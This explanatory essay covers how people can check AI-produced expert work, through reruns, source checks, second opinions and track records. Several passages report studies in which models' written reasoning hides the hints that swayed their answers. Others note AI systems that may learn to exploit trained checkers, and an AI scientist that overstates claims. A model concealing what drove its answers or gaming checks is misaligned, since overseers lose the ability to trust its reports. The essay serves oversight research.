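Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein had studied how experts such as fire commanders make good decisions quickly. They expected to disagree when they compared their views, but they mostly agreed. They concluded that intuition becomes reliably skilled only when the environment is regular enough to provide valid cues and the expert has had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them.

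Nurses in neonatal intensive care can learn to recognise infections because a baby who is becoming seriously ill is likely to show early signs, and experienced nurses have seen many sick babies and found out what happened to them. In one study, nurses could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers then questioned them about particular cases and identified a range of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs seen in adults. The researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and turned them into a training programme, so at least part of this tacit judgment could be written down.

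Long-term political forecasting fails the first condition. Philip Tetlock spent about 15 years studying such forecasts and found that highly educated and experienced experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein think the problem lies in the task, because large historical developments are too complex to predict. More practice won't help if there are no reliable patterns to learn, and training an AI system on more history presumably won't either.

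An expert's confidence doesn't help tell these cases apart. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how they would do. He still felt certain after results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless.

Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who often had hunches about which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked by feeling their tongues without washing hands between patients, which gave them the disease and made the predictions come true.

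According to Kahneman and Klein, auditors can be skilled at judging hard data such as unpaid customer bills and much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. An overseer should therefore consider the task as well as the profession.

### Whether a model's written reasoning explains its answer

AI models seem to avoid the nurses' difficulty, because they readily give reasons. Many write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning is faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. People's explanations of their own decisions are often unfaithful in this sense, and Kahneman and Klein warn researchers not to expect decision makers to explain their decisions accurately.

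In a common test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and another said that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the answer in a written hint. According to an AI judge, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. A different automatic method put the average at 82.6%.

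Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those about their own earlier answer. DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8%, compared with 39% in 2025. Young suggests the rate may have been higher because the new hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient or the model had been updated.

These figures may somewhat understate how faithful the models are. Young ran each question only once without a hint, and a model can change its answer between identical runs, so the hint may not have caused some of the switches. But reasoning that mentions a hint can still misrepresent everything else that influenced the answer.

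An overseer who sees only the final answer learns even less. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the models' reasoning mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of their final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Another method is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered one step in each of a model's correct solutions, for example by changing a 2 to a 7, then deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. If the written steps determine the answer, the error should carry through to the end.

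Gemma 2, a small model from Google, followed the altered step to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school-level maths problems, 22.3% on general knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. On the school-level problems, it nearly always reached the right answer without commenting on the mistake. Changing a number or an operation in harder arithmetic problems misled the model 64.5% of the time, so the difference comes mostly from task difficulty rather than the kind of alteration.

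Two people who labelled a sample of the results thought some wrong answers on the harder tasks had other causes, so the 40.9% may be too high. The models in this experiment were also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One trained specifically to reason was less likely to carry the errors through.

Larger models can also settle on an answer before their written reasoning shows it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined the internal calculations of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B as the models wrote. The researchers could read off the final answer much earlier than a monitor that saw only the text, especially on easy recall questions. Stopping the models as soon as the answer seemed settled cut the text by up to 80% on general knowledge questions and up to 30% on graduate-level science questions, with similar accuracy.

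Some of the written reasoning did reflect how the model reached its answer. Models backtracked almost only in responses where their internal calculations also showed a large shift in belief. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* likewise cites earlier findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. So written reasoning is probably most informative on hard problems, where the overseer also has the most trouble checking it.

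### Steps that a computer executes

Suppose an AI system recommends approving a loan and writes that the company's assets are 1.5 times its liabilities. The ratio may be correct without being the reason for the recommendation. The application might also mention that a well-known bank has already agreed to lend, which could have influenced the model as the professor's opinion did in Young's experiment. If the overseer corrected a figure in the written reasoning, the recommendation might not change.

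The AI system could instead hand over a program that makes the recommendation:

```
assets = 900
liabilities = 600

ratio = assets / liabilities                      # 1.5
print("approve" if ratio >= 1.25 else "refuse")   # prints "approve"
```

Here the steps do produce the output. If the overseer finds that the liabilities are really 800, the ratio falls to 1.125 and the program prints "refuse". The other bank's decision can't affect the result, because the program never uses it. Young describes a method called Faithful CoT that works this way. A model translates a question into a program, and running the program gives the answer.

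Executable steps are a faithful record only of the calculation. The model also chose the ratio and the limit of 1.25, and it may have set the limit low because it was already biased towards approving the loan. Young points out that many questions can't be translated into a program. Even for this loan, the overseer needs to know whether 1.25 is a sensible limit for this kind of company, and judging that may take a lender's experience.

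## Which expert tasks can be rerun, and how far

Most expert work, like the loan recommendation, mixes calculation with judgment, so an overseer will usually learn more by splitting a report into claims and asking whether each one can be checked by rerunning the steps. Asking this about the whole report rarely gets a useful answer.

### Sorting a claim

The overseer starts by writing down the claim in the author's exact words, with any conditions attached. The audit for AI-produced research described in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) begins this way. The paper also lists small decisions that can spoil a check, such as replacing a statement with an easier one, loosening a tolerance, or reporting "verified" when the code has only compiled.

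The overseer then asks four questions about the claim:

1. Are the inputs fixed and available?
2. Can a machine execute every step from the inputs to the output?
3. Did someone set an acceptance criterion before the rerun?
4. If the output meets the criterion, does that settle the claim?

Missing inputs, manual steps and a missing criterion can often be fixed, so the overseer can send the work back. A criterion can also be bad. Dong cites an expert audit of SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems for testing AI models, which found tolerances so tight that they rejected correct solutions. But if a claim goes beyond anything the program calculates, fixing the files won't help, because a matching output wouldn't settle the claim.

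*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* also recommends changing one item at a time and rerunning the check. In the earlier example of symptom scores, changing the patients' ages would leave the result at 4.6, which would show that the analysis hadn't adjusted for age.

The answers put each claim into one of four classes:

- Settled by a rerun: the answer to all four questions is yes.
- Rerunnable with judgment at the edges: a machine can execute the steps, but someone had to choose the data, the method or the interpretation, and another reasonable choice might change the conclusion.
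- Traceable to sources only: there is nothing to execute, but the overseer can open the document that the claim relies on.
- Resting on judgment: neither a program nor a document can settle the claim.

Numbers and citations need different checks. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes an AI auditor that compares experimental values with the raw results. For citations, the auditor confirms that the cited paper exists, then reads it to see whether it supports the claim. The cited paper may still be wrong even if it supports the claim.

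### A memo about a job-training programme

Suppose a city has paid for a year of job training and asks an AI system whether to extend the programme. The system returns a short memo with eight claims, along with the enrolment, spending and wage records and the code it used.

| Claim | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Of the 412 people who enrolled, 309 (75%) finished | Settled by a rerun | A script can count the entries in the enrolment file |
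| The programme cost $6,000 for each person who finished | Rerunnable with judgment at the edges | A script adds up the spending, but someone decided how much shared rent and staff time to include |
| A year later, those who finished earned $2,400 a year more than similar residents | Rerunnable with judgment at the edges | The code reproduces the difference, but someone chose which residents count as similar |
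| The extra earnings will cover the cost in two and a half years | Rerunnable with judgment at the edges | $6,000 ÷ $2,400 = 2.5, provided the gain is real and lasts that long |
| A similar programme in another city raised employment | Traceable to sources only | The overseer can read the other city's evaluation |
| The state grant can pay for a second year | Traceable to sources only | The overseer can read the grant agreement |
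| Local employers will still want these skills in three years | Resting on judgment | Past data can inform a forecast but can't confirm it |
| The city should extend the programme | Resting on judgment | The answer also depends on what else the city could do with the money |

The overseer can rerun some of the work behind four of the eight claims. Doing so settles only the enrolment figures, which matter least to the decision, and only if the enrolment file is right.

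The overseer should probably spend the most time on the earnings claim, because the payback period and the recommendation both depend on it. People who sign up for training may be more determined to find work than those who don't, so they might have earned more anyway. The comparison also leaves out the 103 people who dropped out.

With the code, an overseer can easily test how much these choices matter. Suppose the overseer compares the trainees with people who applied too late to get a place, and the difference falls from $2,400 to $800. The payback period then rises from two and a half years to seven and a half. The overseer can now see that the case for extending the programme depends on the choice of comparison group, though the rerun doesn't settle which group is right.

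The AI system could also make the claim easier to check by narrowing it. A rerun can show whether the trainees earned $2,400 more than the people listed in `comparison.csv`. But the council wants to know whether the training raised earnings, and it would still have to work that out for itself.

### Other kinds of expert work

The next table classifies the main claim of each kind of work. An actual piece of work often contains claims from several classes, as the memo did.

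| Work | Usual class of the main claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem proving | Settled by a rerun | A proof assistant such as Lean can check every step, once someone has confirmed that the formal statement is the right one |
| Tax preparation | Rerunnable with judgment at the edges | Software can apply most of the rules, but someone has to decide whether a trip was really for business |
| Software changes | Rerunnable with judgment at the edges | Tests show how the program behaves in the cases they cover, which may not include what users need |
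| Simulated engineering design | Rerunnable with judgment at the edges | The simulator will calculate the same stress again, but an engineer has to judge whether it models the real part and its loads |
| Data analysis | Rerunnable with judgment at the edges | The code reproduces the estimate but doesn't justify the choice of data and method |
| Laboratory experiments | Rerunnable with judgment at the edges | The overseer can rerun the analysis of the readings but has to trust the record of how someone obtained them |
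| Systematic reviews | Traceable to sources only | A script can repeat the search and combine the results, but someone has to read the studies to check what they found |
| Legal memos | Traceable to sources only | The overseer can read the cited laws and cases, but applying them to the client's situation takes judgment |
| Diagnostic image reading | Resting on judgment | Replaying an AI model on the same scan shows whether it is consistent, not whether the diagnosis is right |
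| Strategic advice | Resting on judgment | Nobody can observe what would have happened under the other strategy |
| Choice of research questions | Resting on judgment | The value of a question often becomes clear only after people have worked on it |

Laboratory work is hard to place because a physical measurement can be stronger evidence than any calculation, yet an overseer with only the files can't repeat it. Ding and colleagues describe robotic laboratories that make a thin film, measure its conductivity and use the result to choose the next film to make. If a model wrongly expected a film to conduct well, the measurement exposes the mistake. But it isn't reliable evidence about films outside the range the robot tried. A laboratory can also misidentify a new material if none of its instruments detects the feature that sets it apart. An overseer who makes a new film to check the result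 is collecting new data, not rerunning the original measurement.

In engineering simulations, some AI systems save time by replacing the simulator with a trained model that approximates its results and estimates the confidence of each one. Ding and colleagues point out that such a model can give a wrong result with high confidence for a case unlike those in its training data. The overseer therefore needs to run the original simulator, at least for the designs that matter most.

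A claim can also be wrong even when an overseer has checked every citation and found no errors. An AI system that reads chest X-rays can point to a real cloudy patch and still name the wrong disease. An AI system that writes a systematic review can describe every study correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion, for example because studies with disappointing results were never published.

### A ranking of checks by how hard they are to fool

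Ding and colleagues rank checks on AI research in eight tiers, by whether passing the check means that the claim is true and by how hard it would be for an AI system to pass without being right.

| Tier | Check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | A formal proof checker | Theorem proving |
| II | Tests that a computer executes | Coding |
| III | A physical measurement or a simulator | Robotic laboratories |
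| IV | Comparison with cited sources | Literature reviews |
| V | A stand-in score, such as one from a trained model | AI systems that repeatedly try to raise their own score |
| VI | A human expert's judgment | Research by people and AI together |
| VII | Weak signals, such as agreement between AI agents | Teams of AI agents |
| VIII | An AI model's own judgment | AI models that grade AI output |

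By these criteria, a quick automatic test ranks above an expert's careful reading, because an AI system can mislead the expert with a persuasive account. But a check that is hard to fool may cover very little. A unit test checks one behaviour of a program, while an expert might notice that the program solves the wrong problem. Deciding whether a source supports a claim also takes judgment, so the line between tiers IV and VI is unclear in practice.

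The tiers apply to individual claims, and one AI system can make claims in several tiers. Ding and colleagues give the example of an agent that designs computer chips. Hidden tests check its circuit code, so claims about the circuit's behavior are in tier II. Another AI model judges the aspects of the layout that simulation doesn't score, so claims about those aspects are in tier VIII. Similarly, an agent may find an equation that fits held-out data very well. The data can confirm the fit, but many other equations might fit equally well, so it is still an open question whether the agent has found the true physical law.

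A passed test can make the untested claims around it look more reliable than they are, which Ding and colleagues regard as a recurring problem in research on AI agents. Their classification of medical work varies with the claim being checked. One of their tables puts medical research in tier III, because researchers can check it against clinical or laboratory evidence. Elsewhere they discuss predictions about clinical trials alongside the weakest checks, because nobody can compare a prediction with the result of a trial that hasn't taken place.

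### How experts judged the claims of one AI scientist

The classes describe only how an overseer can check a claim, but tests of Kosmos, an AI system from the company Edison Scientific, suggest that this is related to how likely the claim is to be wrong. Kosmos takes a dataset and a research goal, works for up to 12 hours and writes several reports. In an average run, it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. Every statement in its reports cites either a paper or the notebook it came from.

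In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked expert scientists to confirm or refute 102 statements from three reports. The experts confirmed 85.5% of the statements based on data analysis, 82.1% of those based on literature and 57.9% of those that combined the two into an interpretation. The percentages imply 47 of 55, 23 of 28 and 11 of 19 statements.

With only 19 interpretations, the true rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 77%. Still, the gap between interpretations and data analyses is probably too wide to be due to chance alone. The claims that could not be settled by running a program or consulting a source were also wrong most often.

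These figures come from the experts' own analyses and literature searches, not from reruns, because the experts saw neither Kosmos's code nor the papers it cited. Rerunning Kosmos's notebooks might have reproduced all 55 data statements, including the eight that the experts refuted. Experts could at first mark a statement as unsure. If a statement was unclear, the researchers clarified it and asked for a definite verdict, which may have helped some statements pass.

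In one project, Kosmos analysed chemicals in the brains of mice whose bodies had cooled. For the 15 chemicals with the largest changes, its estimates were almost identical to those of the scientists who had collected the data. Kosmos then tried to rule out that the brain was making certain molecules from scratch. The data couldn't support a firm conclusion, because they recorded the amount of each chemical at one moment, not how fast the brain was producing it.

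Mitchener and colleagues say that Kosmos tends to overstate its claims and to confuse statistical significance with scientific value. They also didn't evaluate whether Kosmos had chosen the most useful analyses. A typical report contains three or four discoveries with about 25 claims each, and the researchers know of no automatic way to tell which claims are accurate, new and important.

In *When AI Does Science*, an outside audit, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) tested three Kosmos hypotheses about how cells and tumours respond to radiation. They rebuilt each analysis and checked whether the genes Kosmos had picked did better than genes picked at random.

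| Kosmos's hypothesis | Random genes that did at least as well | Auditors' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The activity of five DNA-repair genes predicts how strongly a cell reacts to radiation | 75.6% | False |
| A gene called OGT predicts one part of the reaction in breast cancer cells | 34.1% | Not supported |
| A gene called CDO1 predicts another part | 0.39% | Supported |
| A set of 12 genes predicts whether prostate cancer returns after treatment | 1.7% on ranking patients by risk, 37.4% on the size of the effect | Uncertain |

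The two genes in the middle rows belonged to one hypothesis. Rerunning Kosmos's own code would not have produced any of these percentages. The auditors had to decide that random genes were a fair comparison and write new code to run that comparison, although a machine could do everything after the decision.

The verdicts aren't final either. The DNA-repair test used only four cell types, so even a perfect match between two rankings would have a p-value of 2/24, or about 0.08. "Unsupported" would therefore be a fairer verdict than "false". The support for CDO1 may also be weaker than it looks. About 39 of the 10,000 random genes did at least as well, so if Kosmos found CDO1 by searching thousands of genes in the same data, it could easily have found such a gene by chance. The auditors used the datasets that Kosmos had already analysed, and new data would be a better test.

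### Working code and rejected papers

AI agents can complete every executable step of a project and still fail at the research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished machine learning papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and credits for graphics processors. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results on a six-point scale.

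The agents reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied a single script to reproduce all the results. Nine of the 11 colleagues who made predictions beforehand had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The log analysis found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to improve their results, but the original authors still gave the papers a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections.

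One agent had to design a way to detect when the inputs to a certain kind of model no longer resemble its training data. After several attempts failed, it concluded that no signal inside the model could help. The original author who reviewed the paper called this conclusion "a huge leap". Rerunning the agent's steps could confirm that the signals it tried didn't work, but not that every other signal would fail.

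The other agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents relied mainly on small, artificial or hand-picked data. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the experiments, which made the papers more accurate but no more useful. Each agent stopped with more than half of its model budget unspent.

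A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from another developer, had most of the same problems. But two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers had answered the same questions in their own way, and they knew that AI had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues also say that some of them were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Newer models may have better judgment. In a later test called TasteVal, one chose experiments more efficiently than human experts.

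The testers gave the agents their research questions, but the agents still made mistakes in choosing data, interpreting failures and deciding when to start again. Rerunning the steps can't check those decisions.

### How much work has an output that someone can check

Nobody seems to have counted how many work tasks fall into each of the four classes. The nearest substitute is an index that Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) built for *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, using 17,951 task descriptions from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. They wanted to know which tasks AI could learn through reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts a task many times and gets a score for each attempt.

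An AI model first judged whether someone could do each task mainly by digital means. Of the 17,893 tasks with a valid score, 43.9% failed this test and got a zero. The model rated the rest from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions. The lowest averages were 4.4 for task variability, where a low score means that every case is different, and 5.2 for verification. A verification score of 1 means that only rare experts can judge the result and they disagree, while 10 means that a program can check it completely, so a fully automatic check is far from typical even among digital tasks.

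The final index runs from 0 to 100. Tax preparers score 70.85, among the highest of the 894 occupations, which fits the place of tax preparation in the task table. But the index is only a rough guide to what an overseer can rerun, partly because it gives all eight dimensions equal weight. Suppose a task scores 1 for verification and 8 for everything else. Its average is 57 ÷ 8 = 7.125, and its index is

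(7.125 − 1) ÷ 9 × 100 ≈ 68

A task whose results hardly anyone can verify could therefore score almost as high as tax preparation. Such a task would be unusual, because verification scores tend to rise and fall with most of the other scores. But mental health counsellors score above the median occupation, even though the scoring guide uses psychotherapy outcomes as an example of something experts dispute.

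The index also counts grading by an AI model as verification. That may be enough for training, where scores only need to be right often enough over many attempts to be useful. But an overseer has to decide about a single piece of work, and the grader may be wrong about it.

Other differences make the index too low. Floor sanders score zero because their work is physical, but anyone can see whether a floor is smooth. Variety also makes a task harder to learn without making it harder to rerun. An overseer can run the code for two data analyses even if they have nothing in common.

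When two other AI models scored the tasks, they ranked occupations in nearly the same order. This suggests the ranking is stable, but the models could be missing the same things. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a list of separate tasks leaves out tacit knowledge and the relationships that hold a job together. On an older index discussed in the paper, AI raters disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that combine mental and physical work.

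### Whether the boundary will keep moving

Whether work can be checked by rerunning it or needs judgment depends partly on the tools available. As formal proofs become easier to produce, proof checkers can verify claims that once relied on expert reviewers. Ding and colleagues describe similar efforts in other fields, such as design agents that test each decision with validated engineering software. Developers are also training AI models to act as checkers. To make the checkers harder to cheat, some use one AI system to look for ways around a check and another to fix the weaknesses it finds.

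Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink think even subjective tasks may become trainable if someone can break them into criteria that are easier to check. Companies already build simulated offices, with email and chat, where AI systems can practise whole jobs. If this continues, much of the work that now seems to require judgment may turn out to be testable.

The opposing view is that these manufactured checks are weaker than the ones they imitate. Ding and colleagues cite a study which found that agreement with the right answer drops sharply once a program can no longer verify the result, a drop the study calls a "reliability cliff". A trained checker is also a model, so it can make mistakes that another AI system may learn to exploit. When a judgment is broken into criteria, someone still has to decide whether they are the right ones.

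Both views are probably right about different claims. Rerunning should keep becoming possible for more claims where the obstacle is missing data, a manual step or the lack of a simulator. This will happen much less for claims about the distant future or about what people should value.

The city's memo contains claims of both kinds. If more people apply next year than the programme can take, the city could draw lots for the places and decide in advance how to compare earnings. The people who won a place and those who didn't should differ only by chance before the training, so a rerun would come much closer to settling whether the training raised earnings. The council would still have to decide whether any gain is worth more than a new bus route for the same money.

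## Second opinions and track records

Rerunning the AI's steps will not show the city council whether local employers will still want the programme's skills in three years. For a claim like this, an overseer can ask other people or AI systems to judge the same case, wait for the outcome, or look at how earlier judgments of the same kind turned out.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two reviewers each read the same 100 AI-written assessments and decide which ones to approve.

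| | Second reviewer approves | Second reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer approves | 70 | 10 |
| First reviewer rejects | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 of the 100, but much of that could be luck. Each of them approves 80% of the assessments. Two people who approved 80% at random, without reading anything, would both approve 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and both reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

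kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

= (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The kappa for these reviewers was a bit more than a third.

Kappa can be very low when almost every case gets the same verdict. If the reviewers both approve 90 of 100 assessments and each rejects a different five of the other 10, they agree 90% of the time, yet kappa is about −0.05. The low value is reasonable because they never agree on a rejection, so an overseer who wants to find the bad assessments would learn little from them.

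A high kappa doesn't show that the reviewers are right. Two people who learned the same mistaken rule can agree on every case.

### How far apart experts can be

Many expert judgments are numbers rather than verdicts. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) defines noise as variation between judgments that ought to be the same, such as two doctors' diagnoses of identical patients. Its best-known example comes from an insurance company.

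In 2015, according to Insurance Thought Leadership, Kahneman gave a series of cases to 48 of an insurance company's underwriters, who decide how much to charge for a policy. In an interview quoted by Conversable Economist (2019), Kahneman says the cases were realistic, routine ones about insuring financial firms against fraud. To compare two underwriters, the researchers divided the difference between their premiums by the average of the two. If one charges $9,500 and the other $16,700, the difference of $7,200 is 55% of the $13,100 average.

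That was also the median difference, whereas executives had expected about 10%. Among claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, the median difference was 43%, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*.

A noise audit like this one doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. Whatever the correct premium is in the example, at least one of the two underwriters must be wrong by $3,600 or more. The errors don't cancel out across the company, because it loses money when policies are priced too low and loses customers when they are priced too high.

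Before relying on an expert to review an AI system's work, an overseer can send a few identical cases to several experts, who must not confer, and compare their answers. If the experts' insurance premiums for the same case differ by 55%, one expert's approval of the AI system's premium is weak evidence, since a colleague might have rejected it. An AI premium that differs from an expert's by 20% would also be no cause for alarm. The many-analyst studies found a similar spread in statistical work.

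### Two readers for every mammogram

In some professions, every case gets a second opinion. In many breast screening programmes, including Germany's, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a meeting or an arbitrator may then settle disagreements, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. This takes a lot of skilled time, though fewer than 1% of British screening images show signs of cancer.

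A British trial called EDITH is testing whether AI can reduce radiologists' work in breast cancer screening. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it started in Cambridgeshire in November 2026 and should involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. At least one radiologist will still read every image, according to Zhang's Chinese news report *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026). If the trial goes well, some images may need only one radiologist in future.

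EDITH has no results yet, but MASAI, a Swedish trial of a similar idea, does. Its AI software decided whether each mammogram needed one reader or two and helped radiologists spot suspicious areas. With AI support, radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under ordinary double reading, and their reading work fell by 44.2%, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

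Those figures don't show how many cancers the readers missed. To count those, the researchers had to wait for interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and that were diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The true ratio of the first rate to the second could plausibly be from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI support isn't much worse than double reading, but it can't establish that AI support prevents interval cancers.

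Radiologists in the MASAI trial could see what the software had marked, so their opinions were not independent of it. The marks may help a radiologist find a tumour they would have missed, or may lead them to neglect an unmarked area. MASAI measured the combined effect, which is enough to choose between screening methods. But an overseer who wants to count the AI system and the radiologist as two independent opinions needs a design like that of ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists in that trial didn't see the AI results. One radiologist plus AI detected about as many cancers there as two radiologists.

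### What independence is worth

Suppose three reviewers answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single reviewer.

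Shared errors also make unanimous verdicts less trustworthy. Three independent reviewers all agree in 52% of cases, and they are right in 98.5% of those. Three reviewers who share every error agree in all cases and are right in 80%. An overseer who sees three matching verdicts can't tell from the verdicts alone whether the reviewers share errors.

Most real panels are somewhere in between. A standard formula converts *n* reviewers into an equivalent number of independent ones, using the average correlation between their errors, *ρ*, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones:

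effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculated the effective number of independent models for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. Each model correctly picked the better of two responses 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided as much independent information as about 1.4 independent models, or 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56). They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would have. The effective number doesn't predict how accurate a vote among the models will be.

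### How often language models make the same mistake

Different models often choose the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues examined multiple-choice results from 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did accurate models from different companies. On questions about Colombian law, wrong answers matched 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026).

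A majority vote among models can be less accurate than a single good model. In the Colombian test, the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but an overseer without an answer key wouldn't know which model to believe.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, while nine independent models of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The models' majority answer was right 72% of the time overall, compared with about 94% if their errors had been independent. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 people, and some of the sentences were ambiguous,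 so part of the shortfall may reflect disagreement with people rather than error.

Adding more models to a vote can't help with problems that every model gets wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them. That is 5.2% of the problems, about two and a half times the share predicted from correlations between pairs of models. An overseer who has measured how often two models fail together may therefore underestimate how often all the models in a large panel will.

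Choosing the second model from another developer helps less than one might hope. Suppose two models check false claims, and they wrongly accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of them. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show that the share both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If each model accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors (*ρ*) is 0.36, both accept 0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16, or about 9.8%. Lowering *ρ* to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while cutting each model's error rate to 15% instead reduces it to 6.8%. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, reading the verdicts from the models' internal calculations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way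 of reading the verdicts, that share rose slightly. An overseer choosing a second checker should therefore give its accuracy priority over its difference from the first.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no answer key. The overseer asks each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "40 is less than 50" and "40 is more than 50". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. But a model that accepts only the false claim also passes, so passing is only weak evidence that a model is right.

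One human reviewer probably adds more independent evidence than a third language model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions, so the comparison is rough. The reviewer should write down a verdict before seeing the models' verdicts.

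### Scoring forecasts against outcomes

Sometimes the overseer can wait and see who was right. This works best if the AI system has given probabilities, because "the supplier will probably deliver on time" is hard to score. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't.

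| Supplier | Forecast | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | On time (1) | 0.01 |
| B | 0.8 | On time (1) | 0.04 |
| C | 0.7 | Late (0) | 0.49 |
| D | 0.6 | On time (1) | 0.16 |

The score is 0.70 ÷ 4 = 0.175. Lower is better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. Someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25, so the AI system's forecasts seem better than guessing. But three of the four suppliers delivered on time, and someone who knew only that overall rate and forecast 75% for each would have scored 0.1875, only slightly worse than the AI system.

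Exaggerating doesn't improve the expected score. If a forecaster believes the chance is *p* but states *f*, the score they should expect is

(*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The first part is smallest when *f* equals *p*, and the second doesn't depend on what the forecaster states, so a forecaster who wants a good score should state what they believe.

Four cases are far too few to judge anyone. Even if an adviser gets eight out of ten yes-or-no questions right, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. With 320 right out of 400, the range narrows to about 76% to 84%. The cases also have to resemble the one the overseer now faces, since a good record on deliveries of office paper is weak evidence of good judgment about an unfinished chip factory.

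A track record is most useful for decisions that come up often and have quick results, conditions that also allow human experts to develop reliable intuition. It is least useful for a decision a client makes once, such as whether to merge with a rival.

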